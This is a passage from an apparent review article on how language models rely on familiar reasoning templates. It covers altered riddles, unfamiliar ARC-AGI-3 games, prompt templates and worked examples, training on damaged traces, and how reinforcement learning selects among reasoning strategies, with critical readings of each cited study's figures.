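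Jang and colleagues prefer a different measure of accuracy, which counts only attempts in which the model seemed to understand the changed condition. GPT-4o-mini judged this by comparing the first 15 paragraphs of the model's response with the correct solution. An answer without long reasoning may fit entirely within 15 paragraphs, so for such answers the judge may in effect have been selecting correct solutions, which would make the models without long reasoning look better than they are. The choice of measure reverses the result for one of the other pairs. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did slightly worse on the puzzles than its paired model, Qwen2.5-32B, by the researchers' measure, but better when all attempts count (38% compared with 30%).

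Some of the mathematics problems also have faulty answer keys. In one, the solver must find all real numbers x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key lists 3 and −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. In another, the solver must find the smallest possible value of a sum that includes a real number b greater than 1. No smallest value exists, because b can always be a little closer to 1. With a faulty key, a careless solver can score higher than a careful one, which would exaggerate the harm from long reasoning. The results on the puzzles are less open to this objection.

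To test whether long traces cause the errors, Jang and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B's reasoning and made it answer immediately. Stopping it after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 31% to 42% on the altered problems and fell from 86% to 68% on the originals. The altered problems are often much easier than the originals, so they may need less reasoning. The results also fit the study's finding that in reasoning models' wrong traces, the share of paragraphs resembling the old solution grew as the trace went on.

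The results for o4-mini were the opposite. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 27% to 39%. On the altered AIME problems, accuracy was 19% at low effort, 25% at medium and 23% at high. The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because a model at low effort can still finish a short line of reasoning, while an interrupted model is cut off. Even for Qwen3-32B, long reasoning does not always strengthen a familiar answer. In *DERELAB*, extended thinking suppressed the model's bias towards earlier beliefs.

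An instruction may work better than a limit on length. Jang and colleagues added hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the conditions as stated. The most effective of the three versions raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, and on the altered MATH500 problems from 31% to 41%, without lowering it on the originals. This suggests that some of the errors occurred because the model treated the alterations as the user's mistakes, which is reasonable when a question is almost identical to a famous one.

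All of these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier. Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models, but without extended reasoning. It is not yet clear whether the reasoning models of late 2026 still give the original answers to altered riddles.

### Unknown games mistaken for familiar ones

More recent evidence comes from games instead of riddles. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, including their reasoning traces.

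The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout, Pong and other classics because of a loose visual resemblance. GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. It then acted on rules that did not apply.

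These games have no original version to compare them with, so they are not matched pairs. The analysis also found that models often noticed what an action did without working out how it helped them reach the goal, and that they sometimes kept a false theory because it had happened to work. The Decoder does not report how many runs involved false analogies, so their share of the failures is unclear.

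Claude Opus 4.7 also acquired a misleading template during a game. It solved the first level in 37 actions on the assumption that clicking a target would move its character there instantly. The game requires the player to match shapes and push them. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. This is closer to Luchins's experiment than the riddles are, because the model learnt the misleading method from its own recent success.

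GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. False analogies are evidently not a permanent barrier to playing unfamiliar games, but the scores cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra makes fewer of them or abandons them sooner.

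### New wording with the same answer

If models depended entirely on familiar wording, rephrasing a problem should lower their accuracy even when the answer stays the same. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with counting problems. One program generated each problem and another calculated the exact answer. The researchers then obtained a version in more natural language with the same mathematical structure.

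One of the generated problems is to count the sequences of 4 elements that can be drawn from 14 if element 8 must come immediately before element 10. In everyday language, this could become counting the ways to choose 4 of 14 runners and line them up with Ana directly in front of Ben. In both versions, the pair forms a block that can go in 3 places, and there are 12 × 11 ways to fill the other two positions, so the answer is 3 × 12 × 11 = 396.

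On a sample of 300 pairs, GPT-5.5 answered 92.6% of the generated versions and 94.6% of the reworded versions correctly. It solved both versions of 91.8% of the problems, so it almost never failed a reworded version after solving the generated one. GPT-5.1 scored 82.3% and 80.3% but solved both versions of only 74.2% of the problems. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each failed the reworded version of about one in ten problems they had solved in the generated version.

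Some of this inconsistency could be ordinary error. These models get about a fifth of the problems wrong, and they might make an arithmetic slip in one version but not the other for reasons unrelated to the wording. Giving them two rewordings of each problem, or the same wording several times, would help separate ordinary error from the effect of the wording.

The result for GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the model does not depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against template reliance, because the problems were new and rewording them did not change the correct answer. The model had no famous solution to repeat, and a standard counting method that worked on one version would work on the other. GPT-5.5 also mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, so it may still be misled when a new problem resembles an old one.

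## Giving the model a template in the prompt

Altered riddles test solutions a model already knows from training, but researchers can also supply a template in the prompt, as an instruction, a list of steps or a worked example. They can then give the same model the same problem with and without the template and see whether the answer changes. Using the same problem avoids a weakness of labelled traces, in which a model may explore more just because the problem is hard.

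Adding a template to a prompt can change the answer for reasons other than the shape of the argument. A list of steps makes the prompt longer and may lead the model to write a fuller answer. A worked example may include a formula or number that the new problem needs. A fair comparison would therefore use a second prompt of the same length, with a template for a different kind of problem, and neither prompt would contain part of the answer.

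### Instructions built from successful traces

Li and colleagues, who labelled traces with 28 cognitive elements, turned their results into prompts. For each type of problem, they took the sequence of seven elements most closely linked to correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a prompt describing that sequence, with a goal and five actions for each element. The prompt for dilemmas has three phases. The model first identifies the values and constraints that conflict, then generates alternatives and selects a way to choose between them, and finally examines the decisive details and checks that its conclusions are consistent.

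The researchers tested 15 open models on 11 types of problem. For each model and type, they aimed to choose 25 problems that the model had solved and 25 that it had failed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three groups of five models. The ill-structured problems, which have no clear goal or single correct answer, are case analyses, design problems and dilemmas.

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas alone |
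|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the smallest models, lost 13.1 points overall. Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan is itself demanding, so it disrupts a weak model more than it helps. The pattern has exceptions. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, also in the weakest group, lost 22.7 points on well-structured problems but gained 21.3 on ill-structured ones. Even the strongest models lost 4 points on logic puzzles.

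These gains are hard to attribute to the order of the elements because the researchers did not try an equally long prompt with a different order. The prompts range from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas, where the strongest models gained most. The grading may also favour the guided answers. For problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote the instructions. Guidance could therefore improve a score by making the response resemble Claude's.

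The choice of problems can also make an unguided second attempt seem to help strong models and harm weak ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any given dilemma well, and researchers pick 25 that it got right and 25 that it got wrong. If it tries all 50 again, it should get about 45 right, which looks like a gain of 40 percentage points. A model with a 20% chance would get about 10 right and appear to lose 30 points.

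This matters only if the researchers compared the guided answers with the original ones. They do not say whether the models also answered again without guidance. The strongest group's unguided accuracy was 59.0% rather than 50%, which could mean that these models did answer again, or that they had failed too few problems to make up half of each sample.

### Steps retrieved for each problem

*Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses templates mainly to shorten reasoning. It splits 3,340 templates for mathematical problems into steps, such as "take logarithms of both sides", and builds a graph from them. Each step has an arrow to the next step in its template and links to similar steps in other templates.

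To assemble a template for a new problem, a program keeps only the steps tagged with the problem's topic. It picks a starting step that resembles the problem, giving a small bonus to steps that open a template. It then moves through the graph, collecting up to eight steps. Each candidate step's score is its similarity to the problem, which is at most 1, plus 1 if it comes next in the current template.

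This rule leaves little room for combining templates. The next step in the current template scores 1.3 if its similarity is 0.3, while a step from another template with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. As long as similarities are positive, the program cannot leave a template before its end. Ahmed and colleagues also tried retrieving whole templates, and for four of the five Qwen3 models this gave slightly higher average accuracy than assembling steps.

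Reasoning models often disregard instructions about how to reason, as Chen, Mao and colleagues found when they tried to change the patterns in Qwen3's traces. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested putting the template either in the prompt with the problem or at the start of the model's own reasoning. In the second version, the template is a first-person statement that the model will follow the steps. It ends mid-sentence at "Using step 1", and the model continues from there.

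The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics competitions. The last column compares the total number of tokens when the template is in the reasoning with the total when there is no template.

| Model | No template | Template in the prompt | Template in the reasoning | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17% | 16% | 5% | −63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45% | 42% | 32% | −25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% | 65% | 67% | −12% |
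| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 68% | 63% | −11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 74% | 69% | 0% |

With the template in the prompt, accuracy changed little and the models used slightly more tokens. With the template in the reasoning, most models used fewer tokens, but accuracy fell for four of the five. Each competition has few questions, so a single question is worth between 2.5 and 6.7 points, depending on the competition, and differences of a few points mean little. The two smallest models' losses are too large to explain this way.

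Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method maintains accuracy. In the text, they report 83% accuracy for Qwen3-8B when the template is in its reasoning, but their results for the four competitions average 63%. On GPQA's science questions, putting the template in the reasoning halved Qwen3-14B's output and lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 42.3%. With the template in the prompt instead, accuracy was 59.6%.

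One problem asks for xy, given that x and y are both greater than 1 and that logₓ(yˣ) and log_y(x⁴ʸ) both equal 10. With a = logₓ(y), the equations become xa = 10 and 4y/a = 10. Multiplying them gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. When the instruction to take logarithms was placed in its reasoning, the model reached this answer in 920 tokens, compared with 6,022 without a template and 6,746 with the template in the prompt.

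The short solution also contains a poor check. The model offered x = y = 5 as a valid example, although log₅(5⁵) is 5, not 10. In the long trace without a template, the model tried the same numbers and noticed that they failed. The error did no harm here, but a check this poor could miss a wrong answer on another problem.

Shorter reasoning also contained fewer changes of direction, which the researchers counted by looking for words such as "however" and "alternatively". For Qwen3-0.6B, the average fell from 29 to 5 per answer. Some of the lost changes of direction were presumably useful, because accuracy in the competitions also fell, from 17% to 5%.

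### Phrases injected during reasoning

A template can also specify only the types of steps and their order. *InjectRBP* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used six step types, called behaviours: stating an objective, progressing, summarising, exploring, verifying and concluding. A program recognises a step's type by its opening words, much as ReasonOps does. For example, "Wait" signals verifying and "Alternatively" signals exploring.

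The researchers use a program to steer the order of steps while the model is reasoning, rather than describing the desired order in the prompt. The program draws a type for the next step based on the types of the last two, then inserts an opening phrase of that type for the model to continue from. This avoids much of the trouble with length and leaked content, because a word such as "Wait" is short and contains nothing about the problem being solved.

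Wu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the next step's type. InjectCorrect copies the frequencies found in the model's own correct traces. If verifying followed two consecutive exploring steps in 30% of cases, the program would choose it 30% of the time. InjectRLOpt also learns from incorrect traces. It estimates how often each choice led to a correct answer, favours the more successful choices and gives less weight to those with few examples.

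The table shows each model's accuracy without injection and with InjectRLOpt, averaged over five runs. MBPP is a set of programming problems.

| Model | GPQA | MATH | AIME 2025 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6% → 64.4% | 93.8% → 94.2% | 69.3% → 71.1% | 58.8% → 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 63.3% | 93.6% → 93.3% | 59.3% → 67.3% | 57.4% → 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% → 59.5% | 92.5% → 93.3% | 58.7% → 66.0% | 56.0% → 56.5% |
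| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% → 53.2% | 92.9% → 92.9% | 55.3% → 64.0% | 55.2% → 55.8% |

The largest gains were on AIME 2025, and accuracy on MATH and MBPP hardly changed. InjectCorrect had smaller effects. Its largest gain was 5.3 points, for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA by 1.6 points.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.7 points amounts to two or three more correct answers per run. All four models improved, so chance is a less likely explanation. But Wu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of problems for learning the patterns. If the patterns came from the same 30 problems, the gain might be smaller on new ones.

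They also blocked individual patterns in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on GPQA. Preventing the model from concluding directly after exploring and verifying lowered its accuracy from 58.7% to 56.1%. Blocking most of the other 11 patterns changed accuracy by about a point or less. The unmodified model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, so these results provide little evidence that any one pattern is essential.

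### Worked examples that lower accuracy

For years, showing a model a few solved problems before a new one was a standard way to improve its answers. Doing this can worsen the answers of reasoning models, so DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-R1 without solved examples.

The usual examples were written for weaker models, so their poor quality might explain the harm. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using solutions from DeepSeek-R1. For each question, a program found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 solved ones and placed them before the question. The researchers tested five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

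Accuracy fell for every model. On AIME 2025, one example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the style of the examples was not new to them. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the models copied the wrong method, because three long traces also add a lot of text to the prompt.

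Wang and colleagues give an example of copying. The solved problem asks for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1–8, that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The target problem asks how many eight-digit numbers using each of the digits 1–8 once are divisible by 22. The model copied the two groups and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

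The step's conclusion is correct, although the researchers present it as misleading. A number is divisible by 11 if the two sums of its alternating digits differ by a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, and it cannot exceed 26 − 10 = 16. It must therefore be 0, which makes both sums 18. To be divisible by 22, the number must also end in an even digit, and a model that forgot this would get the count wrong. The example is therefore good evidence that the model copied the step, but it only weakly supports the claim that the copied step caused the error.

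In their other example, the model made a clear error. Eight people choose from sixteen chairs in a row so that nobody sits next to two others, which rules out three consecutive occupied chairs. The solved problem prohibits certain neighbouring pairs, and its solution lists every pair of neighbours. A similar list would have helped with the chairs, but the model did not make one and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. That condition allows only 9 sets of chairs, while the correct one allows 2,907.

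Wang and colleagues then had the model write its reasoning trace with a worked example in the prompt, but removed the example before the model gave its answer. The answers were more accurate than when the example stayed in the prompt throughout, but less accurate than when the model never saw an example. The example therefore seems to do some of its harm through the trace and some when the model writes its final answer.

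With a longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve, the examples improved accuracy. The model compares the example problem with the new one, notes which techniques should transfer, and solves the new problem from those notes without seeing the example's reasoning. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 34% without examples to 48%. With an added stage in which the model revised its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 12 points. Part of these gains may come from the extra work on the problem, which a model that answers directly does not do.

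### Fit, resemblance and capability

A template is more likely to help if its method fits the problem. Ahmed and colleagues tested an unusually close fit. They changed the numbers in competition problems, built a graph of steps from these near-copies, and gave the models the original problems. With the steps in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 77% to 89% and the two smallest models each gained about 8 points, but Qwen3-4B lost 3 points. The steps described operations rather than particular numbers, so the models had fewer details to copy.

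The evidence that fit matters is weaker for patterns of step types. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B patterns from MATH, it scored 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 58.7% without patterns. It scored 57.8% with patterns from GPQA and 56.7% with patterns from programming. This suggests that mathematical patterns help with mathematical problems. On MATH, however, the model scored almost as high with programming patterns (93.2%) as with patterns from AIME 2025 (93.4%).

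Similar wording doesn't reliably show that a template fits a new problem. The problem about close four-digit numbers and the one about divisibility both use the digits 1–8 but have different goals, and a program that searches for similar wording can easily retrieve one for the other. Such a mismatch seems more likely to mislead the model when the template is a full worked solution than when it is an abstract step, because the solution also contains conditions and intermediate results specific to the old problem. Insight-to-Solve reduces this risk by making the model state the differences first and then hiding the old reasoning.

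Whether more capable models benefit more from a template depends on what it requires them to do. Long instructions helped the strongest models most in the experiment by Li and colleagues, although there are doubts about how they chose the problems. With injected phrases, Qwen3-4B gained 8.7 points on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B gained only 1.8. An injected "Wait" only requires a model to continue the sentence, whereas a 1,215-word plan has to be understood and remembered while the model solves the problem. Even the 32-billion-parameter model became less accurate as Wang and colleagues added more misleading examples.

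## How training teaches templates and selects among them

Unlike a template in the prompt, which affects one answer, training changes which templates a model uses from then on. Developers usually train reasoning models in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict traces that people or other models have written. In the second, it attempts problems itself, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Researchers have tested which parts of a trace a model learns from in the first stage, and whether the second stage teaches it better strategies or only makes it better at choosing among those it already has.

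### Damaged traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out what in the traces the model had learnt from, they took 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ, damaged them in several ways, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each damaged set. They also trained a copy on a similar number of traces with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

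| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

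(The paper prints 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on wrong answers lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points, while shuffling the steps lowered it by 10.2 points and removed most of the benefit of training. The smaller drop is less certain, because 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from solving three fewer of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. Shuffling lowered accuracy by at least 7 points on each of the four test sets.

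When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from the training traces, the trained model used reflective words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much. Its accuracy was 53.5%, no better than before training. Removing those words from the traces did little harm. Kou and colleagues likewise found that models can get much better at reasoning without writing "wait".

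The row with 2.7% shows that content matters too, so Li, Cao and colleagues overstate their results in their subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Training on many random digits apparently does little harm, perhaps because the model can already do arithmetic and random digits follow no rule that it could learn instead. When every digit is random, the model has no correct calculations left to learn from and loses abilities it had before.

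Besides disrupting a trace's structure, shuffling removes the support for some steps. If one step finds that x = 7 and the next uses this value, reversing them puts the step that uses the value before the step that finds it. The shuffled traces still contain the same number of each type of step, so the model evidently needs examples in which each step follows from the ones before it, not just examples that contain checking and backtracking.

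### Correct steps in wrong traces

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on traces from a larger one, separating traces with right answers from those with wrong answers. In discussing their results, they note that a single mistake can make a trace's final answer wrong, so the wrong-answer traces may still consist mostly of correct steps.

One of their tasks was Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5 and 8 and the target is 18. A trace might contain two attempts, 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 and 2 × 8 + 5 = 21, and then end with the second as its answer. It never reaches the solution, 2 × 5 + 8, but its calculations are correct and it demonstrates how to search.

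Before training, the three models could solve almost no Countdown problems. After training on wrong-answer traces, they solved 16–21%, about half the 34–38% they solved after training on right-answer traces. This gap is much larger than the 3.2-point gap in the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already solve more than half of its test problems.

On competition mathematics, Chandra and colleagues also compared training on the traces with training on solutions written by people. Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy was about 23% with model-written traces and 17% with human solutions, and even traces with wrong answers led to higher accuracy than the human solutions. They attribute this to familiarity. The smaller model found the model-written traces easier to predict from the start of training, and the human solutions became more effective when a language model paraphrased them. The comparison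 is weak evidence about the effect of correctness alone, because the human solutions also differed from the traces in wording and probably in how much working they showed.

Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier result by Havrilla and Iyer that fits both studies. Models tolerated many isolated miscalculations in their training examples, but even a few logical errors that corrupted all the later steps harmed performance.

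Some tasks need only one template. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, call these patterned reasoning tasks. Their main example is deciding whether two numbers in a company's reports refer to the same fact, such as a treasury share figure that appears in a table and again in a paragraph. For every pair, the solver follows the same four steps: find each number, work out what it measures, check that the company and date match, and decide.

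The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations written by professional annotators, then trained it further with rewards for correct answers. Using only a tenth of the explanations made a negligible difference, and making 25% of them wrong while keeping the four steps had, in their words, "minimal impact". The other 75% were still right, and the second stage could have corrected what the wrong ones taught, so this result is limited evidence that form matters. They also described the four steps to a strong language model and had it write explanations, which worked about as well as ten times as many human-written ones.

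Pang, Cao and Luo do not extend this to mathematics or programming in general, where no single procedure fits every problem and a model also has to learn which strategy to choose.

### Selection and improvement

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each result, for example by comparing the final answer with the known correct answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of failed ones.

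This can raise accuracy in two ways. If each attempt uses one strategy s, then

accuracy = Σ P(s) × R(s)

where P(s) is the probability that the model chooses the strategy, R(s) is the strategy's success rate, and the sum runs over all the strategies. Suppose a model has two strategies with success rates of 0.9 and 0.4. If it chooses them equally often, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If it chooses the better one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, although it has not got better at either.

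The model could also reach 0.85 by choosing the two strategies equally often and raising the weaker one's success rate from 0.4 to 0.8. Researchers can't distinguish this improvement from selection using a benchmark score alone. They have to label the strategy in each trace and measure each strategy's success rate before and after training.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with number puzzles, long sums and variants of competition problems. In one task, the model gets two sides of a scalene triangle (one with no equal sides) and has to count the possible whole-number lengths of the third. With sides of 4 and 6, the third must be longer than 2 and shorter than 10, which allows seven lengths. Two of these, 4 and 6, would make two sides equal, so the answer is five. In some traces the model only worked through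 the inequalities, and in others it also checked that the triangle was scalene.

For most tasks, a language model sorted the traces into such groups. Chen, Li and Zou had the trained model continue from the opening of a trace by the original model, which let them measure a group's success rate separately from how often the model used that group. After training, models used groups with high success rates more often and those with low rates less often. The success rates sometimes hardly changed, most clearly in the number puzzles.

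The word "sometimes" matters, because their mathematical explanation assumes that the success rates never change. Under this assumption they calculate where training should end up:

new P(s) ∝ old P(s) × e^(R(s)/β)

Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.25, the two strategies in the example would go from 50/50 to about 88/12. With the much smaller values common in practice, the model would choose the better strategy almost every time. Under the formula, a strategy that starts with zero probability stays there, so selection alone cannot create a new one.

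Training may take a long time to reach this point. It makes a strategy more common when the strategy's success rate is above the model's current average, and does so faster if the model already uses the strategy often. Suppose the best strategy succeeds 90% of the time but the model chooses it in only 5% of attempts, while another succeeds 70% of the time and is chosen in 70% of attempts. If the remaining attempts succeed 10% of the time, the average is 56%. Training will reinforce the second-best strategy first and favour the best one only slowly. Chen, Li and Zou argue that this is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning, which can make a good but rare strategy more common.

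Their evidence varies more in subject than in problem, since each competition task used 32 variants of a single problem. For the long sums, the "patterns" were only ranges for the number of lines of working, so preferring one pattern meant preferring a certain length.

### Forward and backward reasoning

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had learnt. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could rely less on arithmetic it already knew.

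In an evaluation problem, the solver gets a starting number and a list of operations. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11, adding 8 to 5 gives 13, which reduces to 2, and multiplying by 3 then gives 6. In an inversion problem, the solver gets the result and has to find the starting number.

The forward strategy applies the operations in order. It suits evaluation problems, but in an inversion problem the solver must carry an unknown x through every operation and then solve an equation such as 3(x + 8) = 6. The backward strategy undoes the operations starting with the last, which suits inversion problems but is awkward for evaluation problems.

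Krishnamurthy and colleagues first trained models on problems with two to five operations, with worked solutions that used only the forward strategy, only the backward one, or either at random. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Strategies in the worked solutions | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems | All problems |
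|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model with only the backward strategy had no others to select from, so its gain on inversion problems came entirely from using that strategy better. It made no progress on evaluation problems and did not discover the forward strategy. The model that had seen both strategies learnt to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. This is more useful than settling on one strategy, because neither works well on both types of problem.

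Selection was largely complete after about 40 training steps, while improvement continued for longer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call selection the main source of the gain, but a rough check using the table suggests that both mattered. If the model that had seen both strategies had always chosen the suitable one without getting better at either, its accuracy would have been about 70%, compared with about 55% if it had improved at both but still chosen at random. These estimates use success rates from the single-strategy models, and the same method gives 41% for the starting point instead of the measured 47%. They are still precise enough to show that the model needed both selection and improvement to reach 95.7%.

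The difficulty of the practice problems affected whether reinforcement learning improved selection between strategies or the strategies themselves. When it used problems with only two to five operations, the model with both strategies rose from 47.0% to 60.0% on the longer problems, while the forward-only and backward-only models fell by 9 and 6 points. Practice at the old difficulty level evidently improved selection but not the strategies themselves.

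This experiment also shows how a strategy can become more common during training simply because more of the problems reward it. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used practice sets in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model was using forward reasoning where it worked rather than favoring it in general. Backtracking might become more common in reasoning models for the same reason, if their training problems often reward it.

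Reinforcement learning helped the model solve problems that chained three to five parts only if the worked solutions used earlier in training had included chains of two, so it did not teach the model to combine skills from scratch. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues found that models could learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone, so the need for earlier examples may depend on the task.

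Selection also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the model with both strategies finished at 51–54% in three of four configurations, about as low as the single-strategy models. It may have settled on one strategy before it learnt when to use the other, but the reported figures do not show whether it did.

### A strategy lost on harder problems

In those experiments, models were trained and tested on the same kind of problem. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) tested whether a strategy selected by training generalizes to harder problems, and found that it often did not.

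Their task is to run a function backwards. The model sees the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and has to find different inputs that produce it. Suppose each output digit is the absolute difference between an input digit and the next one, with the last digit compared to the first. For the output 123, a solver can choose 0 as the first digit, then 1 and 3, because 3 differs from 1 by 2 and from 0 by 3. This gives the input 013, while starting from 1 can give 124.

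Pang and Wang call this strategy derivation, because most of the digits follow from the equations. The alternative is enumeration, in which the solver guesses a whole string, checks it, and guesses again. There are only 1,000 strings to try with three digits, but ten billion with ten.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two solutions required. On six new functions of the same kind, the resulting model, Mono, scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its traces. It then took four harder tests:

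- three to six solutions instead of two
- outputs of six to ten digits
- both of these changes together
- functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input

Asking for more solutions had little effect, and accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three tests, the share of traces that used derivation fell below 50%. Accuracy was lowest, at 6%, on the functions that change the length. In most failures, the trace kept trying digits until it reached the length limit.

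This is almost the reverse of the Einstellung effect, in which Luchins's participants kept using a practised method after it had stopped working. On problems where a practised method would still have worked, Mono switched to one that was unlikely to work.

The labelling method may exaggerate the change. A language model labelled the traces and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100. But its instructions put traces stuck in repetition in a separate category, even if they began with valid derivation, and Pang and Wang counted this category as enumeration. Some of the apparent drop in derivation may therefore come from traces that began with valid derivation and then got stuck repeating themselves.

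### Repair with one-solution problems

To get the model to derive answers again, Pang and Wang replaced half of the training problems with ones that have exactly one solution. One such problem uses a function that reverses the string and adds 1 to each digit, with 9 becoming 0. To get from the output 405 back to the input, the solver subtracts 1 from each digit, which gives 394, and reverses the result to get 493. These problems are no closer than the other training problems to the harder tests, which ask for several solutions, and are not clearly more difficult.

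The new model, Mixed, did about as well as Mono on the original kind of problem. On the functions that change the length, Mixed used derivation in 92% of traces and had an accuracy of 25.2%, compared with 48% and 6.0% for Mono. Over three training runs, accuracy averaged 21.7% for Mixed and 5.3% for Mono, so Mixed still failed on most of these problems.

Pang and Wang explain the effect by how much each step narrows the search. Finding one six-digit string among a million takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. Deriving one digit supplies log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, while rejecting one guess removes only a millionth of the candidates. They show that, on average, reinforcement learning credits each token by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer, even though the program checks only that answer. A guess has a fair chance of earning a reward when many inputs are valid but almost never succeeds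 when only one is, so training favours derivation more strongly when there is a single valid input.

They tested this explanation by making guessing less rewarding in other ways. Shortening the maximum response from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 made derivation more common, and so did forbidding certain digits in the solution. Training a model on a larger variety of functions with several solutions did not help, so variety alone does not explain the repair.

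Models that used derivation more often were not always more accurate. When three-quarters of the training problems had one solution, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than the Mixed model. It made more errors carrying out the steps and sometimes gave fewer solutions than the problem required.

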